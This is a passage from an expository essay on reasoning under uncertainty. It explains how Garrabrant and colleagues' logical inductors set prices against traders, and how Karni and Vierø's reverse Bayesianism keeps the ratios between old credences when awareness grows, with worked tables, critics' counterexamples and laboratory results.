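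| Day | Price | Trade | Cash | Net worth if φ is true | Net worth if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.40 | Buy 1 | −$0.40 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| 25 | $0.60 | Sell 1 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 40 | $0.40 | Buy 1 | −$0.20 | $0.80 | −$0.20 |
| 70 | $0.60 | Sell 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 90 | $0.40 | Buy 1 | $0.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |

The trader gains 20 cents each cycle and never risks more than 40 cents. If the swings went on forever, the trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor they must stop. Other traders use narrower gaps, such as buying at 49 cents and selling at 51, and gain 2 cents a cycle. Swings of every size must therefore die out, and the price converges.

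Buying at exactly 40 cents is not a continuous strategy, so the trader in the proof buys gradually. It starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and finishes at 40. If it owns nothing and the price is 42 cents, it buys 0.6 of a share. It sells in the same way between 55 and 60 cents, and it never holds more than one share. A trader that bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would profit from each completed cycle, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

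A Bayesian who follows conditionalization perfectly can fail this test. In an example of Demski's, an agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time. Suppose she starts with credence 1/2 in each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis and every tail halves them, so her credences depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. Her credence in the 2/3 hypothesis is above 0.999 when heads lead by ten (odds of 1,024 to 1) and below 0.001 when tails lead by ten. Because the coin is fair, both leads occur infinitely often with probability 1, so her credences never settle.

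A trader could buy a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis whenever tails lead by one, when her credence is 1/3, and sell it when heads lead by one, when her credence is 2/3. The trader would gain about 33 cents each cycle, forever. Yet she considers every one of these trades fair. After each purchase, she thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that her credence will climb to 2/3, in which case the trader gains 33 cents, and a probability of 1/2 that it will sink toward 0 without ever reaching 2/3, in which case the trader loses 33 cents. Her credences satisfy the martingale property, but that property doesn't guarantee that they converge when the coin is one she has ruled out. The trader that forces a logical inductor's prices to converge needs no hypothesis about coins, because it only has to respond to a price.

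### How the algorithm sets prices

To prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that simulates the traders and sets prices that those traders cannot exploit.

The algorithm first lists every efficiently computable trader by going through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. On day n it runs each listed program up to its limit and uses the trading strategy the program outputs, or makes no trade if the program hasn't produced a valid one. Trader k joins on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many traders on any day.

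The algorithm then limits the traders' losses. It stops a trader with a budget of b dollars if, on some earlier day, the trader's original trades would have lost b dollars or more in a plausible world. Otherwise, it shrinks the day's order so that the total loss can't exceed b in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $2 has already lost $1.50 in some plausible world, and its new order could lose another $2 there. The trader has 50 cents left in that world, so the algorithm cuts the order to a quarter of its size, or further if another world requires it. Since nobody knows in advance how much a successful strategy must risk, the algorithm includes copies of every trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

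Next it adds these orders together to make one combined trader. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, so the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2 has weight 1/32. With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2<sup>−k−b</sup> over every k and b. If that copy of trader 3 gains $3,200 in some plausible world, the combined trader gains at least $3,200/32 − $2 = $98 in that world. Any trader with unlimited gains will therefore give the combined trader unlimited gains too.

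Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain anything worth having. Take any list of prices and adjust each one by the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices:

new price = old price + shares bought, but never below 0 or above 1.

Sales count as negative purchases. For example, if the trader buys 0.7 − p shares in a sentence at price p, then at 0.5 it buys 0.2 of a share, which raises the price to 0.7. There it buys nothing, so the price stays the same. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

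The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars from day n's trades in any world. The limit is 50 cents on day 1 and 25 cents on day 2, and the total gain never exceeds $1, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market. It would if any efficiently computable trader did, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

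### What the criterion guarantees

In the limit, the prices obey the probability rules. The prices of theorems tend to $1, and those of contradictions tend to $0. If the price of a proved sentence settled at 95 cents, for example, a trader could gain 5 cents a day by buying one share daily. If φ and ψ exclude each other and the price of "φ or ψ" settled below the sum of their separate prices, a trader could buy a share in "φ or ψ", sell one share each in φ and ψ, and keep the difference. The limiting prices form a single probability distribution, even over sentences that the axioms leave open.

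A simple program can be right in the limit about what is provable by giving every sentence a price of $0 and changing it to $1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors do better because they pick up patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any one input n proves it for that input, but might take 2<sup>n</sup> days. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down however long the run takes. If its price on day n were often well below $1, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, take the profit, and repeat. So for large n the price must be close to $1 by day n, long before the run ends. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying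 enough of them.

Even if the individual outputs remain uncertain, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on input n must add up to about $1 by day n, again for large n.

Where there is no usable pattern, the prices match the frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the digits of pi at positions Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) already has more digits than anyone could write down. The nth digit of pi would be a poor test case because a program can calculate it in polynomial time. If no efficient method can find a group of the selected digits of pi in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten, the price of "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

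Logical inductors are also calibrated if the proportion of true sentences converges. Among the days when the price of that day's sentence is close to 80 cents, for example, that proportion converges to roughly 80% if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence for which it does not. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, yet it will look badly wrong after a billion true sentences in a row. In such cases they can guarantee only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often.

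A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own prices. For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents. If the price were predictably lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If it were predictably higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price becomes so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

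The guarantee of self-trust relates current prices to later ones. For large n, the price of the nth sentence in an easily generated sequence is close to its expected price on a chosen later day, so the martingale property holds approximately. Roughly, if the inductor conditions on its later probability for φ being above 0.95, its current probability for φ is at least 0.95. The exact theorem replaces "above 0.95" with a gradual threshold, because with a sharp one it would be false for sentences that refer to their own future price.

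Logical induction also keeps a form of conditional probability. A logical inductor's prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the deductive process with ψ added. But the actual prices need not move to those conditional prices on the day a proof of ψ appears. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that how their algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent. In Demski's terms, its updates are fluid, because a new theorem changes the prices only through the traders' new orders.

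### How little the guarantees promise at any given time

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. So the prices on any particular day may be incoherent, and the criterion alone gives no reason to trust them.

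No program can calculate for every sentence how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could give, for each sentence and margin, a date after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. You could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is provable, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so for a small enough margin the price will be too low on some day after that margin's date, which shows that there is no proof. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for theories as strong as Peano arithmetic.

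The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. To test one list of prices, it has to calculate the combined trader's gain in every relevant world, and 50 sentences can generate 2<sup>50</sup> worlds, or about a quadrillion. It may have to test a vast number of lists each day, and the number of traders grows daily. It also has no way to concentrate that computation on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is valuable because it proves that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion.

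Logical inductors also fail to become certain of some truths, even in the limit. If a claim about all numbers is true but unprovable, a logical inductor's credence in it does not approach 1 as the inductor confirms it for more and more numbers. This is because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below $1 in the limit. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method whose credence does approach 1 in such cases can both avoid extreme probabilities for unproved claims and be even weakly coherent in the limit.

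Garrabrant and colleagues also leave unclear how their framework handles old evidence, a problem Glymour raised together with the problem of new theories. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, and once he did, the anomaly counted strongly in favour of his theory. An ideal Bayesian would have considered the theory from the start and already taken the anomaly into account, so she would have nothing left to update on.

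### A rival market for unprovable claims

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) call logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. But they object that it doesn't use the structure of sentences about "all" or "some" numbers, that it takes a formal theory as given without explaining why anyone should believe it, and that it doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

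Their complaint about structure is too strong if it means that the price of "some number has property F" is unconnected to the price of "7 has property F". "7 has property F" implies "some number has property F", so its limiting price can't be higher. But the price of "some number has property F" may stay above the limit, as n grows, of the prices of "one of the first n numbers has property F", because the axioms can allow strange numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. The same gap keeps the price of a true but unprovable generalization below $1.

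The deductive process determines which worlds are plausible, so no trader can profit by betting against the theory's axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would prefer a market in which people come to trust formal theories because those theories make money.

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own market, traders bet by playing a game. Suppose a trader owns a share in the claim that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. She may exchange it for a share in a claim about a finite set of numbers she chooses, such as "one of the even numbers from 4 to 1,000 is not the sum of two primes", which a computer can settle. For a claim about all numbers, her opponent chooses the finite set. The market can therefore pay out without waiting for a proof in any particular theory. But the share in the first claim is valuable only to someone who can find a set containing such a number,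 so its price need not match the probability that the claim is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that their market lacks the usual incentive for traders to move a price to their own probability. They relate it to constructivism, a view in the philosophy of mathematics on which proving that something exists requires a way of finding it.

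## Reverse Bayesianism: keeping the ratios between old possibilities

The filmgoer who has just thought of dramas needs a way to get from her old credences to new ones that include dramas. Under Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism, she can give dramas some credence, but she must scale down her credences in the old possibilities by the same factor, so that the ratios between them don't change. The theory appeared first as a working paper, Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), and then under the same title in the *American Economic Review*, as Karni and Vierø (2013). Like many economists, Karni and Vierø infer beliefs from choices. Their axioms are about which bets a person prefers, and they prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms follows the ratio rule.

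### States built from acts and consequences

In this model, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. Formally, it is a function that assigns one consequence to each act. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate this with a student from a paper by Chambers and Hayashi. She is choosing between two universities, A and B, for her doctorate in economics, and she expects to end up with a job at either a research university or a teaching college. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Suppose her credences are:

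| State | If she goes to A | If she goes to B | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Research | Research | 0.4 |
| s₂ | Research | Teaching | 0.3 |
| s₃ | Teaching | Research | 0.2 |
| s₄ | Teaching | Teaching | 0.1 |

Her credence that A would lead to a research job is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and for B it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If she prefers research, she will choose A.

If there are m acts and n consequences, they give n<sup>m</sup> states, all of which Karni and Vierø call conceivable. A state is null if the agent doesn't care what she would receive in it, as if she gave it probability zero, and feasible otherwise. The acts and consequences generate the list of states, which most decision theories take as given, so discovering a new act or consequence also determines which states are added.

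Suppose the student realizes that she might get a job in the private sector. With three consequences and two acts, there are now 3² = 9 states: the four she had and five in which at least one university leads to a private-sector job. This is an expansion. One of Karni and Vierø's historical examples is syphilis. Europeans already knew that sex could transmit diseases, but syphilis was a new consequence.

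Suppose she instead hears of a third university, C. Three acts and two consequences give 2³ = 8 states. Each of her old states splits in two, depending on whether C would lead to a research job or a teaching job, so this is a refinement. The invention of option contracts was this kind of discovery, because it gave investors a new way to gain and lose money.

The model also covers the discovery of a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. If the student had been certain that B never leads to a research job, s₁ and s₃ would have been null. Meeting a research professor who studied at B would make them feasible. In Karni and Vierø's example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. Karni and Vierø don't regard such a discovery as a genuine expansion of the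 agent's universe, since the states were already on her list. But conditionalization can't handle it, because it never raises a credence from 0.

### The ratio rule

Write π for the student's credences before the discovery and π* for those after it. When she discovers a new consequence, the rule is that for any two old feasible states s and t,

π*(s) / π*(t) = π(s) / π(t).

Suppose she gives the five new states a total credence of 0.2. The old states then share 0.8, and she multiplies each old credence by 0.8:

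| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| s₃ | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| s₄ | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Five new states together | not on the list | 0.2 |

State s₁ is still four times as likely as s₄. If she now conditionalized on one of the four old states being the true one, she would divide her credence in each by 0.8 and return to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The method is called "reverse" because ordinary conditionalization leads from her new credences back to her old ones. The arithmetic is the same for a new link, with the formerly null states in place of the new ones.

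When a new act is conceived, a pair of states replaces each old state, and the rule preserves the ratios between the pairs' total credences. The four pairs cover every case, so their credences add up to 1, and each pair must therefore have the same credence as the state it replaces. The student's credence that A and B would both lead to research jobs stays at 0.4, but she may divide it in any way between "C would too" and "C would not". The economists Ahn and Ergin have a rival model without this restriction, in which describing an event in finer detail can raise or lower its total probability.

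### From preferences to ratios

Karni and Vierø start with the axioms of expected utility theory. The agent can rank any two bets, and her rankings never go in a circle. No bet is infinitely better or worse than another. The prizes may be lotteries, such as a 75% chance of a research job and a 25% chance of a teaching job. If she prefers one bet to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportions with any third bet. A better prize in a feasible state makes a better bet, and she isn't indifferent between all bets. These axioms guarantee that she has definite credences and utilities at each level of awareness, but they don't relate those at one level to those at the next.

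Two further assumptions make that connection. The first, invariant risk preferences, is that growing awareness doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over familiar consequences. Someone who prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing must still prefer it after discovering some other consequence. The second, awareness consistency, is that if two bets pay the same prize as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as she did before she thought of those states.

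A pair of bets shows how the ratios follow. In this example, a research job has a utility of 1 and a teaching job has a utility of 0.

1. The first bet offers a 75% chance of a research job in state s₁, and a teaching job in every other case. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.
2. The second bet offers a certain research job in state s₂, and a teaching job otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the student is indifferent between the two.
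3. She now thinks of private-sector jobs. Extend both bets so that they pay a teaching job in all five new states. By awareness consistency she must still be indifferent.
4. By invariant risk preferences, the 75% chance is still worth 0.75. Her indifference therefore means that π*(s₁) × 0.75 = π*(s₂), so π*(s₁) / π*(s₂) = 4/3, which is the old ratio of 0.4 to 0.3.

The same construction works for any two old states. For new acts, Karni and Vierø use a parallel axiom about bets on the pairs of states that replace the old ones. For new links, they use a version of awareness consistency for states that stop being null.

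The assumption about risk turned out to be unnecessary. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, report a proof by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid that it follows from the other axioms. If two bets pay the same prize in all the new states, and one pays one lottery in every old state while the other pays another, awareness consistency already fixes how the agent ranks the bets, and so how she ranks the lotteries.

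The argument therefore depends entirely on awareness consistency. Given expected utility, awareness consistency is equivalent to the ratio rule together with stable utilities, so it can't persuade anyone who already doubts the rule. It does show what that doubt implies about behaviour. A doubter must allow that thinking of private-sector jobs could change the student's preference between two bets that pay the same whenever a private-sector job comes up.

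The argument doesn't depend on expected utility, which many people violate in experiments. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, assume only that the agent has credences and uses them to turn each bet into a lottery. She may rank lotteries in ways that expected utility theory forbids. A weaker consistency axiom is enough for this case, one that compares a bet on a single old state, such as "a research job if s₁ is true", with a lottery at known odds, such as "a 40% chance of a research job". Her ranking of the two, given that one of the old states is true, must stay the same after the discovery.

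### How much credence the new states receive

The rule would also allow the student to give the five new states a total of 0.01 or 0.9 instead of 0.2, since she could still keep the ratios between the old states. She could also divide the total among the new states however she liked.

Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesianism has a matching gap, since it doesn't say what an agent's initial credences should be. It determines all the later credences once the initial ones are given, and their theory determines the earlier credences once the later ones are given. The parallel is exact, but it helps less than it seems to, because a Bayesian already has her initial credences when the evidence arrives and can use them to work out her response. When the student thinks of private-sector jobs, she doesn't yet have her later credences, and they are what she wants to know.

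The gap also affects what the theory predicts about choices. Suppose she likes private-sector jobs far better than research jobs. She may switch to B if she puts the whole 0.2 on states in which only B leads to a private-sector job, but she has even more reason to choose A if she puts it on states in which only A does. The ratio rule allows both assignments. Chambers and Hayashi criticized the theory because it doesn't yield a single prediction about which available act a person will choose after discovering a new consequence. Earlier economists were in a worse position, though. Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966 that traditional consumer theory gave them no way to draw conclusions about a new product from all they knew about a consumer's tastes for existing ones.

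Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows the gap. Act independence means that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what the others would lead to. The student's credences don't satisfy it, because her credences in a research job from A and from B multiply to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while her credence in s₁ is 0.4. Suppose instead that she started with 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. On discovering private-sector jobs, she also learns that the probability of getting one is 0.1 from A and 0.2 from B. The old states then keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the total, and her new credences are:

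| | B: research | B: teaching | B: private | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research | 0.3024 | 0.2016 | 0.126 | 0.63 |
| A: teaching | 0.1296 | 0.0864 | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| A: private | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total for B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1 |

The ratio rule fixes how the four old cells shrink, and act independence fixes how the other five share the 0.28 that they lose. Neither determines the figures of 0.1 and 0.2, which Chakravarty and colleagues assume the agent learns as part of the discovery. In related work on accident law, they describe how this might happen. When a court announces a new standard of care after an unforeseen accident, others who carry out the same activity can use it to work out how likely such accidents are.

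Whether acts are independent depends on the case. Chakravarty and colleagues think groundwater contamination from fracking is probably independent of fires caused by imported liquefied gas. Catching HIV from a shared needle and catching it from unprotected sex are not independent, since both depend on how common the virus is. Independence is doubtful for the student too, because her ability would affect her prospects wherever she studied.

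Without independence, she also needs to know the correlations. Suppose she has her original credences, hears of university C and learns that it leads to a research job with probability δ. Let ρ be the correlation between "C leads to a research job" and an old state with credence p. Her credence that both are true is

δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

For s₁, with p = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, this gives 0.2 if the correlation is zero and about 0.32 if it is 0.5. If several acts might have the new consequence, she would need more information, including the probability that all of those acts would lead to it.

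### Conservative change among philosophers

Several philosophers reached much the same rule while working on the problem of new theories. Steele and Stefánsson list Henderson and colleagues (2010), Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), and Bradley (2017). In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a scientist has credence 2/3 in one theory and 1/3 in another, and the theories exclude one another. If she gives a newly proposed theory 1/4, her credences in the old theories should fall to 1/2 and 1/4. Wenmackers and Romeijn defend this by analogy with Bayes' rule, as making the new credences respect the old ones on the part of the algebra that both share.

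Bradley derives the rule from rigidity. Let P be the old credences, P⁺ the new ones, and O the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true. Then for every old proposition A,

P⁺(A | O) = P(A).

In the scientist's case, O is "one of the first two theories is true", which now has credence 3/4. Her new credence in the first theory given O is 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3, as before. Bradley regards this as conservative change, which means revising only what the experience gives her reason to revise. She thought her first theory twice as likely as her second, and the mere appearance of a third might seem to give her no reason to change that comparison.

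The analogy with ordinary learning is imperfect. Someone who conditionalizes on a proposition already had a credence in it and could reason about what would follow if it were true. The scientist had not considered that O might be false, and was certain of O only because her list of possibilities contained no alternative. Bradley's formula therefore turns her old unconditional credences into credences conditional on O, which she has only just learned to doubt. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for the restricted cases that its defenders discuss, but give counterexamples to the claim that it holds for awareness growth in general.

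### Old states and old propositions

The rule also has more than one formulation, and the formulations can conflict. Karni and Vierø apply it to states, which correspond to the cells of the filmgoer's table. Steele and Stefánsson apply it to basic propositions, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". In their version, the ratio between two basic propositions that exclude each other, such as "French" and "German", stays the same as awareness grows. They leave out negations because if the ratio between "thriller" and "not a thriller" had to stay the same, neither credence could ever change, and the filmgoer could never lower her credence in thrillers to make room for dramas.

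Suppose the filmgoer gives dramas a credence of 1/4 and thinks a drama equally likely to be French or German. Her credence in each old cell falls by a quarter, so each German cell remains twice as likely as the corresponding French one, as the rule about states requires. But her total credence is now 3/8 for French and 5/8 for German, so the ratio of German to French has changed from 2:1 to 5:3, which breaks the rule about basic propositions. The second column of new credences below obeys both rules, and the third obeys only the rule about propositions.

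| | Before | Obeys the rule about states only | Obeys both | Obeys the rule about propositions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French thriller | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| French comedy | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| French drama | none | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| German thriller | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/24 |
| German comedy | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/24 |
| German drama | none | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| German to French | 2:1 | 5:3 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
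| Thriller to comedy | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |

The conflict arises because "French" is true in more cells after the expansion than before, while "French thriller" is still true in only one. To keep the ratio of German to French at 2:1 as well as the ratios between the old cells, she has to think a drama twice as likely to be German as French. The rule about propositions commits her to this opinion about dramas, whatever she knows about French cinema. The rule about states leaves that question open, so it is easier to defend but gives her less guidance.

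Independence removes the conflict. In the column that obeys both rules, the film's language is independent of whether it is a drama. Similarly, in the student's table with act independence, the totals for research and teaching jobs from A are 0.63 and 0.27, which keeps her original 7:3 ratio.

### Discoveries that rule out old states

In the original theory, a new consequence never makes an old feasible state null. Karni and colleagues drop this restriction, because people may discover that something they thought possible is not. In one of their examples, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is certain that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. He thinks that with it he is equally likely to be ready next month or only next year. He then discovers that the drug is so addictive that he would need rehabilitation and might never compete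 again. Never competing again is a new consequence, and the state in which the drug gets him ready by next month becomes null.

Karni and colleagues therefore require the agent to keep the ratios only between states that are feasible both before and after the discovery. Suppose that thinking of private-sector jobs also convinces the student that s₁ is impossible, and that she gives the new states 0.4. The other three old states share 0.6 in the ratio 3:2:1, so they stay at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only one of the athlete's old states is still feasible, so he has no ratio to keep and may divide his credence however he likes between "the drug delays me until next year" and "the drug ends my career".

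He could reach the same credences in two steps, by adding the new states and later conditionalizing on the news that he won't be ready by next month if he takes the drug. The difference matters if he has to decide whether to take the drug after the first step but before the second. He would still have some credence that it would get him ready by next month, so he might take it.

Karni and colleagues allow a discovery to reduce an old state's probability to 0 but not to change the ratios between the states that survive. They justify this asymmetry by saying that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can only support one, never establish it. The restriction on ratios is hard to accept as a general principle, because ordinary evidence often makes one hypothesis less likely relative to another without refuting either. They also say that a state's probability falls to 0 because of some causal theory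 that the agent holds but their model leaves out, such as a belief about addiction. It is unclear why such a theory could reduce a state's probability to 0 but could not halve it relative to the others.

Economists have begun to use the rule in models of strategic behaviour, with a similar restriction. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who is hiring a contractor and hasn't thought of all the costs he might have. The contractor can point out further possibilities before she offers him a choice of contracts. His decision to speak is evidence about his costs and may let her rule out some of the types of contractor she had in mind, so the paper applies the ratio rule only to those she can't rule out.

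The rule suits this problem because the best contract depends on ratios of probabilities. In the standard theory, a buyer orders less than the efficient amount from a higher-cost contractor, so that a lower-cost one won't gain by pretending to have high costs. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the lower-cost types are relative to the higher-cost one. Suppose the buyer thinks low and medium costs equally likely, at 0.5 each, and then learns of a high-cost type, to which she gives 0.2. The other two drop to 0.4 each, but their ratio is still 1:1, so she has no new reason to reduce her order from the medium-cost type.

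Francetich and Schipper find that when there are three types of contractor and the buyer is unaware only of one high-cost type, every type wants to tell her about it. The high-cost contractor would otherwise get no business, and the other two look better by comparison and earn more. With more than three types, some of those she already knew about may lose by telling her, because she may stop designing a contract for them and focus on higher-cost types instead. If she is unaware only of types with lower costs than those she knows about, no contractor tells her.

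### Laboratory tests

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested whether people keep the ratios in practice, and they report the main figures in conference slides, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2023). In the first experiment, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The students did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn of 15 balls, all worth 15 tokens in some sessions and all worth 375 in others. They emptied it into the first urn and asked for new estimates. Adding these balls lowered the true probabilities of the old prizes from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, and gave the new prize a probability of 0.2.

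A real surprise with money at stake would have required lying to the participants, so the experimenters used two conditions. In one, they said truthfully that the original urn contained two prizes and didn't mention a second urn, but the second urn's appearance didn't affect the payment for the first round. In the other, they warned participants that balls worth different amounts might go into the urn, and the new balls did affect that payment. The warning had little effect on the estimates. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1, which left nothing for any other prize.

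After the surprise, participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes by between 0.08 and 0.14 on average, close to the correct reductions of 0.08 and 0.12. The ratio between the two estimates changed by less than 0.04 on average in every group. Only one group departed from the general pattern. Among participants who received a warning and then saw the 375-token balls, the average change in the ratio was almost zero, but the ratio moved in one direction for 61 participants and in the other for 29, an imbalance unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests).

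In the second experiment, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of several virtual urns without knowing which colours they contained. After each draw, they estimated the probability of every colour they had seen and of "any other" colour. Becker and colleagues ran eleven tests for a change in the ratios when a third or fourth colour appeared. Three were significant before correction for multiple tests, and none were afterwards. Some of this agreement is weak evidence for the rule, because many participants left all their earlier estimates unchanged. A button that let them re-enter their previous answers may have encouraged this. When a third colour appeared in one task, 78 of 173 participants kept the ratio constant, and 44 of those 78 had changed none of their earlier estimates.

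The design also favours the rule. As Becker and colleagues point out, the old balls all stay in the urn when new ones are added, so anyone who reasons correctly about the contents will keep the ratio. The experiments show that people can keep the ratio when they are surprised, but they don't test cases in which the new possibility might change the old ones' relative probabilities.

The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to such a case. Participants again showed no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation contained parts of the old one. But when a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model for an entirely different one. This may have been rational, since someone who suspects that the old urn is gone has little reason to preserve its ratios.

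## The critics: why new possibilities may change old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a new possibility can be evidence for one old proposition over another. When it is, they think the ratio between the two propositions' probabilities should change, just as it would after an observation that favoured one of them. The ratio rule is appealing because thinking of a new possibility seems to give no reason to reconsider how the old ones compare, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that many new ideas favour neither side. They dispute the claim that the rule binds every rational agent whenever her awareness grows, which one good counterexample would refute.

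### New theories and new explanations

Nineteenth-century physicists had no credence in special relativity because nobody had thought of it. But they could already ask whether observers moving at different speeds would all measure the same speed of light. Special relativity implies that they would. Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of the theory, and later accepting it, changed physicists' confidence in that answer relative to its rival. The acceptance complicates the example because it came partly from experiments, and so from ordinary learning. But even before accepting the theory, a physicist who gave it any credence had a new reason to expect a constant speed.

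Their second example comes from everyday life. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair, and are not just warm friends or acquaintances. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now think an affair less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than you did before. Suppose your credences change like this:

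| Explanation of the visit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| They are having an affair | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| They are warm friends, and she dropped in | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| They are acquaintances, and she had an errand | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| They are warm friends, and are planning a party | none | 0.500 |
| Total for "warm friends" | 0.15 | 0.575 |

The ratio of "affair" to "warm friends" has gone from 16:3 to 16:23, which does not seem irrational. This change breaks the rule about basic propositions, but it satisfies the rule about states, which is Karni and Vierø's version, because the first three rows are still in the ratio 16:3:1. The physicists can also satisfy the rule about states if their opinions about light stay the same on the assumption that one of the older theories is true. Both examples are expansions, and a defender who applies the rule only to states can accept them.

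Karni and colleagues have their own account of the relativity case, based on the Michelson–Morley experiment. The experiment compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions to look for signs of motion through the aether, a substance that physicists thought filled empty space, and found no difference. They say this result ruled out some old states and left the ratios between the others unchanged, as the athlete's discovery about the painkiller did. Their account fits a physicist who treats the experiment as refuting the old view, but not one who merely becomes less sure of that view after reading about Einstein's theory.

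### The cinema owner

In cases of refinement, the defender cannot appeal to states. In Steele and Stefánsson's third example, you are the filmgoer who has just thought of the distinction between easy and hard language. You have long thought the owner rather simple-minded, so you expect the language to be easy. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

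Suppose that you started with credence 0.5 in "thriller" and 0.5 in "comedy". You now give "easy" 0.8 and "hard" 0.2, and you think a thriller has probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Your new credence in a thriller is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Comedy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
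| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

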